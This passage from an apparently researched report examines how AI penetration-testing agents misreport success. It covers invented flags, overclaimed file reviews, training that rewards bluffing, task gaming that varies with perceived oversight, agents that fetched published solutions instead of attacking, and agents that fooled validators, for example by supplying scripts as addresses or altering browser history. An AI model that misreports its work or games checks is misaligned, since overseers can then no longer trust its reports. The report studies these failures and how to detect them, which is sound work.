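Peng and colleagues also replaced DeepSeek with other models in two scaffolds, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition. CTFSOLVER invented a flag on challenge 028 with Claude Opus 4.6, and XBow-Competition did so with GPT-5.2. The researchers infer that invented flags are "a structural limitation" of current systems rather than a quirk of one model.

The two cases show that models other than DeepSeek also make this error. Peng and colleagues give no rates for the replacement models, so the cases don't show whether better models make it just as often. Both cases also come from the only challenge with bait on its home page. Neither scaffold appears in the table of invented flags, so there was apparently no earlier error for the new model to remove.

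Elsewhere in the study, changing the model does seem to have eliminated a false claim. CyberStrike invented a flag on challenge 022 with DeepSeek but solved it reliably with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 also raised CTFSOLVER's total score from 88 to 106 out of 130. GPT-5.2 is a weaker test of whether progress in models helps, because XBow-Competition's score fell from 77 to 55 when it used that model.

If a scaffold ends the run whenever the model decides it has found the flag, any model that is sometimes wrong will sometimes produce a false success. This is a result of the scaffold's design, and an independent check would address it. But two cases are not enough to show that better models will keep falling for the same bait.

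### Error or learned habit

Most of the cases so far look like mistakes. Training may also teach models to claim success, because developers reward them for finishing tasks and cannot always check whether they did. More capable models would not necessarily make fewer false claims of this kind.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* offers some evidence that carelessness does not fully explain false claims. It gave twelve models sets of files to review, including the code of a billing service for a security audit. Each set was small enough to fit in the model's context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap, even though its context contained the record of which files it had opened.

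The study suggests, citing other research, that training favours apparent success, but it did not test this by varying the training. The scaffold may also affect how often models make false claims. The seven models that ran in Claude Code falsely claimed a complete review in 52% to 74% of their incomplete runs, compared with 10% to 58% for the five that ran in other companies' software. Each model ran in only one scaffold, so the study cannot separate the effects of training from those of the scaffold.

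*Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, comes closer to testing the cause by examining "task gaming", in which a model seeks credit for a task without doing it as intended. Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro did this depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earned points. A plain mistake, such as confusing two login links, should not depend on these beliefs.

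Some false claims fall between a mistake and a deliberate lie. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflicted. Of 135 agents that pursued the task, 41 made false claims, but only eight of those claims were entirely invented. In most of the others, the agent started with something true but drew a conclusion that contradicted other evidence it had seen.

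In 20 of the 41 cases, the agent's written reasoning acknowledged the problem. In 18 of those, the agent then reasoned its way out of the doubt, and in 12 of the 18 it came to treat the false claim as true. Instructing the agents never to lie made little difference, which would make sense if they had already persuaded themselves. These agents were not attacking anything, but a hacking agent might dismiss its doubts about an ambiguous server reply in the same way.

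Pressure to report success can produce false reports too. In a cybersecurity task from *DecepEval* (2026), the rules required independent verification before the agent could mark a job complete, but another instruction urged it to proceed and report success. Agents under such pressure in the benchmark often recognised the true state of the task but overstated how much they had finished. Better tool output would not fix this problem, because it does not come from misreading a reply.

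Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, provide the most direct evidence that rewards can teach models to make false claims. They trained small models to judge whether a Python program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input that made the program fail, which software could check. Or it could answer "correct", which always earned a reward without any check, even when the program was buggy.

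Let *b* be the reward for saying "correct", *r* the reward for a confirmed bug, and *p* the model's chance of supplying a valid failing input. As a first approximation, honesty pays better when:

*p* × *r* > *b*

One model had a *p* of 0.735 before this training. If both answers were worth 1 point, an honest attempt would earn 0.735 points on average and a bluff would earn 1. Honesty would be worthwhile only if a confirmed bug earned at least 1.36 times as many points as an unchecked "correct". The rule predicted the results well. The model ended up almost always bluffing in most runs well below this threshold and in none above it. In a related experiment with logic puzzles, the model's internal activity still indicated the right answer after it had learned to bluff, so it had not simply lost the ability to recognize that answer.

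A very generous reward for finding bugs caused the opposite problem. When *p* × *r* was three times *b*, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy, even though that answer was never rewarded on a correct program. They had carried it over from programs where it was rewarded. A developer who heavily rewards an agent for finding vulnerabilities could cause it to report false ones in the same way.

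Bottman and Oblomkov chose rewards that would expose this effect and used models that were tiny by current standards, so their experiment shows that training can cause the effect, but not that it did so in any commercial model. The same reasoning applies to flags. Suppose a developer trained an agent using the usual benchmark score of 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else. Admitting failure would always earn 0, while submitting a string like the one on challenge 028's home page would occasionally earn 1. The agent would therefore learn to submit anything that looked like a flag. Even a small penalty for wrong flags would make admitting failure the better choice whenever the agent had little evidence for its answer.

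## How often agents make false claims and whether newer models make fewer

Training taught a model to bluff in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, so a more capable model may not be more truthful. To measure how often an agent makes false claims, researchers need a complete list of what it reported and someone other than the agent to judge each item. The university test of ARTEMIS provides both for attacks on a live network, along with results from human testers on the same machines.

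### The university test

Lin and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a computer science department's network. They had access for four days, and the study counted up to ten hours of their work. The professionals and the agents used the same kind of virtual machine and had accounts with student permissions. The IT department knew about the test and let through some actions it would normally have blocked, so the conditions were easier than those a real intruder would face.

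Five agent setups submitted findings. Two were versions of ARTEMIS, one using GPT-5 throughout and the other using five models for its supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for its sub-agents. The other three were Codex with GPT-5, CyAgent with GPT-5 and CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4. Three other scaffolds found nothing, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance.

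The researchers and the university's IT staff reviewed the submissions and marked each one as valid, duplicate or not valid. A valid finding did not require a successful attack. Participants could also earn credit by confirming that all the conditions for a flaw were present, although the scoring favoured those who exploited it:

score for an exploited flaw = *D* + *E* + severity points

score for a flaw that was only confirmed = *D* − 0.2 × *E* + severity points

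Here *D* is the difficulty of detecting the flaw, *E* is the difficulty of exploiting it, and the severity points run from 1 to 8. The mixed-model ARTEMIS came second overall, but false findings neither earned nor lost points, so its rank is weak evidence of how reliable its reports were. The share of valid findings is a better measure of reliability.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Valid share |
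|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| All five agents | 41 | 27 | 66% |
| Ten professionals | 71 | 69 | 97% |

One of the professionals' two invalid findings was a duplicate of an earlier finding rather than false, as was one of the five invalid findings from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS. The study's full list omits two of Codex's seven submissions. That leaves 11 to 13 false findings among the agents' 41, or roughly 30%, and one among the professionals' 71.

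The gap between agents and professionals is large, but the agents' figures come from only five runs, and errors within a run can be related. Three of the four false findings from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were about web applications built with the same program, Streamlit. Counting those three as one mistake would raise that run's valid share from 55% to 67%.

The differences between agents are even less certain. With only eleven findings, a result of 82% is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 95%, and a result of 55% with a true rate from about 28% to 79%. Lin and colleagues say their sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The table is weak evidence that the mixed-model version is more reliable than the GPT-5 version.

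### What the agents got wrong

The three Streamlit reports described pages that anyone on the network could open, and the reviewers did not accept these as flaws. If the pages were reachable but harmless, ARTEMIS overstated these findings. The fourth false finding from that run was more serious. ARTEMIS reported that a remote-control device accepted a default password, and rated the problem critical. This is probably the failed login that ARTEMIS mistook for a success, since no other false finding in its list mentions default credentials.

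The mixed-model version's two false findings were also about access. It claimed to have reached a database through a shared folder and to have entered several systems with reused passwords. Across all the agents, the list contains eleven false findings. The agents rated five of them high or critical, and all five were about passwords or access to a system. An agent working alone would probably base its next step on a claim like these.

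The agents also exaggerated the severity of some real flaws, rating six of their 27 valid findings higher than the researchers' final rating. The professionals did the same for at least seven of their 69.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failed-login error to the agent's inability to use a graphical browser, and expect agents that can use one to make fewer such mistakes. But working from the command line sometimes helped. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose page modern browsers would not load because its encryption was outdated, while the professionals gave up on it when their browsers failed.

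ARTEMIS's triage module first checked that each reported flaw was plausible, affected an agreed target and had not already been reported. It then tried to reproduce the flaw. If either step failed, the module sent the finding back to the supervisor with an explanation. Otherwise, it assigned a severity and wrote the full report.

The triage module still accepted the false login claim, perhaps because it repeated the request, received the same "200 OK" and made the same mistake. Lin and colleagues say triage greatly reduces the risk of false positives, but they did not run ARTEMIS without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. CyAgent has no triage module, yet it had a higher share of valid findings than ARTEMIS when both used GPT-5. It also submitted fewer and simpler findings, which may have been easier to get right.

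A follow-up experiment suggests that the rate also depends on how much an agent knows about the flaw it is looking for. Lin and colleagues had the GPT-5 version search for four flaws that it had missed but the professionals had found. They gave it five levels of hints, with up to two hours for each. With the most detailed hint about a database flaw, it made a single, correct submission, but with only general information it made six and missed the flaw. Across the four flaws, the agent tended to make more submissions when it failed. When it had the least information, it reported only minor, simple or unexploitable flaws.

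Lin and colleagues presented the study at a conference in 2026, but it used models from 2025, including GPT-5, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies behind these models have since released much stronger ones. The largest sets of human-checked reports from newer models come from a different task, searching source code for flaws.

### Reports from source code

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first limited it to selected organisations that would use it for defence. To find unknown flaws with the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*) put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and either wrote a report with a demonstration or concluded that there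 was no flaw. Another Mythos agent then judged whether each report was "real and interesting", which removed trivial bugs.

An agent doing this work has advantages that ARTEMIS lacked. It has its own copy of the program, which it can crash, modify and restart repeatedly. Many of the flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, and a standard tool can detect these when they happen. Carlini and colleagues say that this tool "perfectly" separates real bugs from hallucinations. They sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all proved real.

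The record is slightly worse for a broader range of flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the programme for defenders, describes a review of 1,752 reports that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The reviewers, most of whom worked for outside security firms, confirmed that 1,587 of the flaws (90.6%) were real.

By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 reports of all severities and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). In May, the figure was 1,726 of 1,900 (90.8%). If the November total includes the May reports, about 96% of those reviewed in between were valid. The dashboard combines Mythos Preview with later Mythos models and other Claude models, and the rise could come from better models, better filtering before review, or a change in the programs that Anthropic scanned.

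In November, the dashboard listed 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms had not reviewed 31,590. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* relays a warning from Echo, a software security company, that the reviewed reports were probably not a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes high and critical flaws for review. If only half of the unreviewed candidates were real, about 57% of the whole list would be valid.

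In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objects that Anthropic asks people to trust figures without releasing the details behind them. He also disputes that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Anthropic withholds details so that attackers cannot exploit flaws that developers have yet to fix. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later confirm that it did not change the description. But the fingerprints do not show that a finding is real, and the list is not designed to include candidates that reviewers rejected, so outsiders cannot use it to check the 94.2%.

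Mythos Preview's severity ratings were less reliable than its claims that a flaw existed. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. In a larger sample in May, reviewers confirmed only 1,094 of 1,752 reports (62.4%) as high or critical. Another 493 described real flaws that the reviewers considered less serious.

Help Net Security compared Mythos's severity ratings with later assessments by independent scorers and the software's maintainers. Of 27 published flaws, Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. It had rated eight as critical, but only one kept that rating. It gave a critical rating to a flaw in Temporal, a program for managing automated tasks, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. The ratings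 depended partly on how people install and use the software, which is hard to learn from the code alone.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities in cURL

The cURL project, Kaplan's example of a project troubled by invalid reports, publishes its own assessments of AI findings. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from a Mythos scan of cURL's code. According to SecurityWeek, a third party ran the scan because Stenberg did not have access to the model.

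The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that his team spent hours examining them and accepted one. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives. The false positives described real shortcomings that cURL's documentation already mentioned, but the model had wrongly presented them as security flaws.

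In November, cURL received a much larger batch from OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts on the 45 vulnerabilities that the service reported:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

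The valid share is 11% if a report must describe a vulnerability, but 91% if any real bug counts. The second figure is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, which also uses a broad definition that includes real bugs someone else had already reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they consider the danger too remote. The reports counted on the dashboard may therefore be similar to the ones Stenberg judged, but classified by a different standard.

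Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of these flaws as low severity and one as medium. The cURL project had also raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of the reports a year earlier. Even so, Stenberg thinks the reports are high quality but too often label bugs as vulnerabilities. About 43% of the vulnerability reports that cURL received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch.

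The completely wrong report criticised correct code in cURL and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

### Success on simulated networks

A high rate of confirmed bugs is weak evidence that an agent's claims about passwords and logins are accurate, because an agent studying its own copy of a program doesn't need to break into anyone's account. Tests on simulated networks are closer to a real attack, but they usually measure success rather than the accuracy of each report. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours.

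*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AppSec Adventures, 2026), a summary of AISI's first test of the model, reports that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

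These results put a rough limit on how much harm errors did. If the 32 steps succeeded or failed independently, a 30% chance of completing all of them would require about 96.3% reliability per step, and a 60% chance about 98.4%. The rate of attack-ending errors would then have fallen from 3.7% to 1.6% per step. These figures are very uncertain because each is based on only ten attempts. They also include failures from every cause and leave out false claims from which the agent recovered.

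Anthropic's system cards also report rising scores. Anthropic says in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model is better at finding software vulnerabilities but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In its card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the Anthropic cyber evaluations in the card. Scores for crashes and working attacks measure what a model achieved, so they can rise even if the model also makes more false claims, if the test does not penalise them.

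### What a recovered flag proves

Benchmarks that score only the flag rest on the assumption that an agent got it by carrying out the intended attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. The agents recovered 1,056 flags in about 1,400 attempts.

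The researchers built a system that put the actions of each agent and its sub-agents in order with the target's replies. The system found where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had attacked the target by then. When the flag came from the target, the system counted an attack as demonstrated only if it happened before the flag appeared. When the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, a person decided how the model had obtained it.

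| Where the flag came from | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after a demonstrated attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| The model's reasoning, which a person verified | 115 | 10.9% |
| The target, with no demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Memory or an outside source | 17 | 1.6% |
| A leak, a guess or an unclear source | 3 | 0.3% |

The bottom three rows total 171 flags (16.2%) that had neither a demonstrated attack nor a verified chain of reasoning behind them. In most cases, the challenge exposed its own flag. The agent got credit for an attack it had not shown it could perform, though it had not necessarily broken a rule or made a false claim.

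In one challenge, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro was supposed to download and run a program but could not reach the server. It searched the local system and found only empty files. A sub-agent then declared that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the correct flag without running the program. In another challenge, an agent running Opus 4.8 could not reach the website it was meant to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution, which contained the flag. Unlike the "Script Kiddie" agents, which submitted a wrong flag because it looked right, these two agents submitted the correct flag, so checking the flag alone could not reveal that the attack had never happened.

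Counting only demonstrated attacks lowered the models' scores by 17% to 23% and changed their ranking, so even the order of models on a leaderboard may depend on how they obtained their flags. The share of flags with neither kind of support varied more by benchmark than by model, ranging from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31% on Cybench. Lin and colleagues had compared ARTEMIS with other agents on Cybench before drawing conclusions from the live network. Milner and colleagues did not examine those runs, so the 31% cannot be used to correct ARTEMIS's score.

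Two language models did most of the judging, so some verdicts may be wrong. Security researchers reviewed 92 cases without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with the system on 93.5% of the cases where it had found a demonstrated attack and 86.7% of those where it had found none. On easy challenges, even a person may struggle to tell a simple attack from a shortcut. A quick keyword search could not replace the full review because it marked almost the same share of both groups as suspicious, 28% of the flags from demonstrated attacks and 29% of the unsupported ones.

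Milner and colleagues tested models from about the same period, so their study does not show whether this problem is growing or shrinking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to get flags by forbidden means, with no clear trend as capability increased. A higher benchmark score could therefore reflect better hacking, better recall or more shortcuts.

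### Comparing older and newer models

The 66% from the university test and the 94% on Anthropic's dashboard come from different kinds of work, and different people judged the reports by different standards. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that newer models make far fewer false claims.

| Work | Model | Share judged true | Meaning of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a live network, 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and others | 27 of 41 (66%) | Valid and not a duplicate |
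| Finding bugs in Firefox | Claude Opus 4.6 | 112 of 112 (100%) | Real bug |
| Finding flaws in open-source code, to May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 1,587 of 1,752 (91%) | Real flaw, whatever its final severity |
| Finding flaws in open-source code, to November 2026 | Several Claude models | 6,009 of 6,376 (94%) | Real flaw, even if already reported or unlikely to be fixed |
| Scanning cURL, May 2026 | A Mythos model | 1 of 5 (20%) | Vulnerability |
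| Scanning cURL, November 2026 | Not disclosed | 5 of 45 (11%) | Vulnerability |

The Firefox result shows why comparing across rows is risky. Opus 4.6 is older and weaker than Mythos Preview but has the best record in the table, probably because the bugs were memory errors, which software can confirm immediately. On cURL, the share of reports describing vulnerabilities fell between May and November, but the share describing any real bug rose from two in five to 41 in 45, so whether accuracy improved depends on the measure. The first scan was also tiny, and Stenberg does not know which model produced the second.

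Anthropic's figures for May and November come closest to a fair comparison, because outside firms reviewed both sets of reports in the same programme. They suggest that Anthropic's reports on source code, or at least those it selects for review, have become somewhat more accurate. The figures don't show how much of this is due to the model and how much to the software that filters its reports. In Peng and colleagues' model swaps, newer models still invented flags on the challenge with the bait, which is another reason for caution.

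There is less evidence about live attacks. AISI's results show that newer models can complete longer attacks, which would be difficult if they often relied on false passwords or imagined logins. But completion rates don't measure how many false claims the agents made along the way. A better test would run current models on a network like the university's, record every credential and login they reported, and have the same reviewers judge all of them. Running older models under the same conditions would show how much of any improvement came from the model.

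Even if the error rate is falling, the number of false claims may rise because newer agents produce many more reports. The five agents in the university test submitted at most 13 false findings in total. If 94.2% of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates were real, about 2,200 would be false.

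## Which claims software can check without a person

Validators can reliably tell an agent's false reports from its true ones for some kinds of claim. For other kinds, the same server reply could mean either a serious flaw or normal service, so the validator needs information that the reply does not contain.

### How a validator works

In Dolan-Gavitt's method, the agent reports a flaw and its type. The validator then requires the kind of evidence XBOW has specified for that type, such as a web request that should trigger the flaw. Finally, ordinary code runs the test itself and applies a fixed rule to the result.

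An agent that can test its own claims from a command line can still get them wrong. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent mistook its own machine's password file for a server's because a quoting error in its command made it read the local file. A separate program that repeated the request against the server would not have received the password file.

Suppose the library's agent reports SQL injection in the catalogue's search box. This flaw often produces no visible result, so the validator looks for a delay instead. It asks the agent for two requests, one that tells the database to pause for one second and another that tells it to pause for five. The validator sends both and times the replies itself. If the page normally takes 0.6 seconds to load, the replies should arrive after about 1.6 and 5.6 seconds:

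difference = (0.6 + 5) − (0.6 + 1) = 4 seconds

The normal loading time cancels out, so the validator doesn't need it. If the database doesn't run the instruction, both replies take about 0.6 seconds and the difference is close to zero. A server that is slow all day delays both replies equally.

A brief slowdown during the second request could still produce a four-second gap, so the validator can repeat the test to guard against this. If slowdowns are independent and produce such a gap in one pair of requests out of 50, all three pairs in a set of three will show it only about once in 125,000 sets.

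Dolan-Gavitt thinks the method works because agents are flexible. If a website accepts the request only in a particular encoding, the agent can work out which one, and the validator's job stays the same. Ciccone (2026), in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, explains that XBOW uses the pause because it proves the flaw without downloading or changing any data.

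### Kinds of evidence

| Claim | What the validator looks for | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can read private files or records | A flag that the owner planted there | The owner may allow this access on purpose |
| The server will run an outsider's commands or fetch addresses for them | A visit to a unique address on the tester's own server | The visit does not show what an attacker would gain |
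| A visitor's browser will run an attacker's script | A message box on the target's site, in an automated browser | The agent may have used rights that no attacker has |
| The database obeys outsiders | The difference between two requested pauses | The server may have delayed its replies for another reason |
| A password works | A new session that opens something only that account can see | The account may be bait |

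For the Black Hat project, XBOW attacked its own copies of the applications, which let it plant flags on the server's disk, in the database and on an internal web server that outsiders could not reach. An agent found a flaw in Apache Druid, a database program, by making Druid fetch the flag from that internal server. XBOW had to change the applications' default passwords first, because otherwise agents collected many flags by logging in as the administrator.

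A callback helps when an attack produces no output the agent can see. The validator creates a secret address on a server it controls and waits for the target to contact it. Kaplan warns that such a contact shows only that a path exists, and that agents sometimes treat it as proof that the flaw is exploitable. He wants a finding to count only after a verifiable change, such as access to data or a gain in privileges, and wants a second set of tools or a person to reproduce it from a clean state.

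Some validators also need a baseline of normal behaviour. One XBOW validator checks claims that an outsider can make a website store an error page and serve it to later visitors. It first sends the ordinary request ten times and ignores any part of the reply that varies. It then sends the agent's altered request and checks whether an ordinary request now returns the error page.

This kind of comparison would also make login tests more reliable. If ARTEMIS's triage module had tried a deliberately wrong password when it checked the failed login, it would have received another "200 OK" and could have rejected that reply as evidence of a successful login.

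XBOW had reported 174 flaws by the time of the talk, and 22 of them had received an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Nearly half of the 174 (46%) were reflected cross-site scripting, in which a site sends a visitor's browser a script that an attacker hid in a link. An automated browser can confirm this type of flaw without help from the site's owner. The slides give no count of validated findings that later proved false, although the talk's title promises zero false positives. According to the slides, some of the validators that work without the owner's help have somewhat higher false-positive rates.

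XBOW's record on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, is a better test because the companies judged the reports. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcome of nearly 1,060 reports that its system produced:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted, mostly without a fix | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative" | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
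| New or awaiting review | 158 |

XBOW writes that the companies confirmed every submission, but by its own figures they accepted 49% of the 886 reports on which they had reached a verdict. The share rises to 72% if duplicates count as real flaws. Companies usually label a report "informative" when they see nothing they need to fix. XBOW says many of those reports concerned types of flaw that the company's rules excluded, so most of them may have been technically correct. XBOW's staff also reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne's rules required, so the figures do not measure how well the validators would have done alone.

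### Precision after checking

Two error rates determine how much a validator helps. Let *p* be the share of findings that are true before checking, *s* the share of true findings that the validator accepts, and *f* the share of false findings that it accepts. Then:

precision after checking = *p* × *s* ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

An agent whose findings are true 55% of the time, roughly the rate for the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, would produce 1,100 true findings and 900 false ones out of 2,000. A validator that accepts 90% of true findings and 5% of false ones would keep 990 of the true ones and 45 of the false ones. Precision would rise from 55% to about 96%, but the validator would also reject 110 real flaws, a tenth of those the agent found.

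The result depends heavily on how many findings were true to begin with. With *s* fixed at 90%:

| True before checking | False findings accepted | True after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | 96% |
| 55% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |

An agent that reports every suspicion is closer to the bottom two rows. Precision depends more on how often the check accepts false findings than on how often it rejects true ones. Checking multiplies the ratio of true to false findings by *s* ÷ *f*, which is 18 in the worked example. Halving *f* would double that to 36, while accepting every true finding would raise it only to 20.

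Retrying makes *f* worse. If an agent can submit new evidence for the same claim ten times, and each attempt at a false claim has an independent 5% chance of passing the validator, about 40% of false claims will eventually pass. Nearly all true claims will pass too, and precision falls to about 75%.

The designer of a validator can reduce false alarms at the risk of missing more real flaws, or the reverse. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of a flaw that lets outsiders read files on a server. The validator could require a request that returns the standard file listing the server's accounts, but this produces more false alarms. It could instead require a short program that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. That is much harder to fake, but an agent may fail to write such a program for a real flaw, for instance if the flaw exposes only some files.

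### Evidence without a flaw

Agents sometimes satisfy a validator in ways its designer did not foresee. XBOW's validator for cross-site scripting opened an address supplied by the agent and watched for a message box. One agent supplied an address that was itself a script, so the browser ran the agent's code without any flaw in the target. Another took advantage of XBOW's mistake in switching off a browser protection, and altered the browser's history, apparently to make its own page look like part of the target. In a third case, XBOW accepted a message in the browser's log as proof, and the agent found a way to put one there.

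*RECEIPT* (2026) describes similar behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 and divides it into three types. The agent may contaminate the application's data or source code before the test, cause the script to run through its own browser automation, or demonstrate an "attack" that no real attacker could use or that harms only the attacker. Developers often give agents an administrator's account so that they can explore the whole application. At the library, such an agent might add a script to a page that administrators are already allowed to edit. The script would run and the validator would accept it, but an outsider could not have done the same.

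These cases have fairly simple remedies. XBOW could restore the browser protection and make its validator reject scripts as addresses. A validator can also start from a clean copy of the application and log in with only the rights a realistic attacker would have. But each remedy covers a known trick, and the agent may find another.

Similar problems arise with smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. *SmartPoC* (2025) notes that a model can write a demonstration that passes because it redefines part of the contract it is supposed to attack. The system screens demonstrations for such changes, then runs them and uses the results to decide whether the vulnerability is real. Experts upheld more than 98% of its confirmations on two sets of contracts, though the paper acknowledges that subtle changes may still get through the screening.

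### Whether access was intended

Recovering a planted flag shows that the agent reached the flag's location, but not that the owner wanted to keep people out. Dolan-Gavitt mentions home storage servers whose web pages let users read every file on the machine. An agent can recover a flag from such a server by using it as its maker intended.

Software can often check only part of a claim about access rights. Suppose someone logged in to a library's website opens a loan history whose address ends in 1041, changes the number to 1042 and sees someone else's loans. A program can confirm that the second page opened, but if the person logged in is a librarian, there is probably nothing wrong. The entry on missing authorisation in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a catalogue of types of software weakness, states that someone has to analyse the application manually to decide whether open access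 breaks its rules.

*Getting to "Should I?", Instead of "Can I?"* (Muñoz, 2026) describes how XBOW tried to automate that decision. Muñoz once spent about an hour on a single suspected flaw of this kind, searching public documents and asking around to learn what the application was supposed to do. XBOW's first system had a model list arguments for and against each finding and then decide. This worked better than Muñoz expected, but the model had no information about the application's rules. In the current system, agents first log in as each type of user, browse normally and record what that user can do. The validator then compares each suspected flaw with these records.

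Muñoz says false positives dropped significantly but gives no figures. The approach can also miss flaws, because the records describe what each user can do, which may include things the owner never meant to allow. If every reader can already open everyone's loan history through an ordinary link, the agents will record that as normal.

A person can instead decide what access is intended before the test begins. XBOW's staff planted secrets by hand in parts of Redmine, a project-management program, that certain users should not see. When an agent retrieved one, XBOW had found a real way around Redmine's permissions, and nobody had to make a further judgement about intent. This works for flaws that expose information. It would not help with many of the business-rule flaws Kaplan lists, such as combining discount coupons in ways the shop never meant to allow, because there is no secret to recover.

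### Secret data and severity

Software also has trouble telling whether exposed data is sensitive. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) studied a check for pages that return sensitive data to visitors who have not logged in. They wrote six versions of the check and tested each on 161 replies that the original version had marked harmless.

Two of the six versions searched for suspicious words. When the researchers added the sentence "no password is returned to the client", both reported a leak in 88% of cases. Two others looked for text with the length and randomness of a real credential. The added sentence did not trigger them, but they flagged 79% and 66% of the unaltered replies, because web pages contain many harmless random-looking identifiers. None of the six was both precise and hard to fool.

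A validator could at least compare what different visitors see. If the staff list that the library's agent reports as a leak is also visible without logging in, and the contact page links to it, the finding is probably overstated. The comparison would not help answer Blueinfy's question of whether the names in a downloaded table belong to real people, but the developers could answer that in advance by marking their test records.

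Severity depends on similar facts about how an organisation uses its software. *Inside AWS Security Agent* (2026) explains that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a model score each validated finding with a standard severity formula. The model can use evidence from the actual attack, which a name-based rating lacks, but AWS does not report how often the scores are right. For XBOW's HackerOne reports, the companies that received them rated the severity.

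### A second model as judge

When a fixed rule can't check a claim, a developer can use another model to check it. AWS combines rule-based validators with model-based ones that try to carry out the attack themselves. Its security experts also write requirements in ordinary language, which AWS says are much harder to get around than narrow rules.

In one AWS experiment on 40 web applications with known critical flaws, an agent succeeded on 92.5% when a grader told it after every action whether the attack had worked, and on 80% when it had to judge for itself. The missing grader may not explain the whole difference, because the second version also lacked instructions about flags. But AWS notes that some attacks give no visible sign of success.

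The security company Ethiack uses a model called the Verifier to review the complete log of each attack. *AI Pentesting Without the Noise* (Conde, 2025) gives two examples of false findings that the Verifier rejected. In one, the agent reported that it had stored a malicious script in a job description, but the log showed that it had only noticed text already there. In the other, the agent inferred from varying response times that it had made a server contact internal machines, but the Verifier found no evidence of such contact. Ethiack reports false-positive rates below 1% for two types of flaw on a public benchmark, although Conde says the method is "not foolproof".

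Other developers have had less success. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports on a bug-hunting agent with a validation bot whose only job was to disprove findings. The bot reduced false positives from 80% to 60%. If those percentages are shares of all findings, the formula implies that a true finding was only about 2.7 times as likely to pass as a false one.

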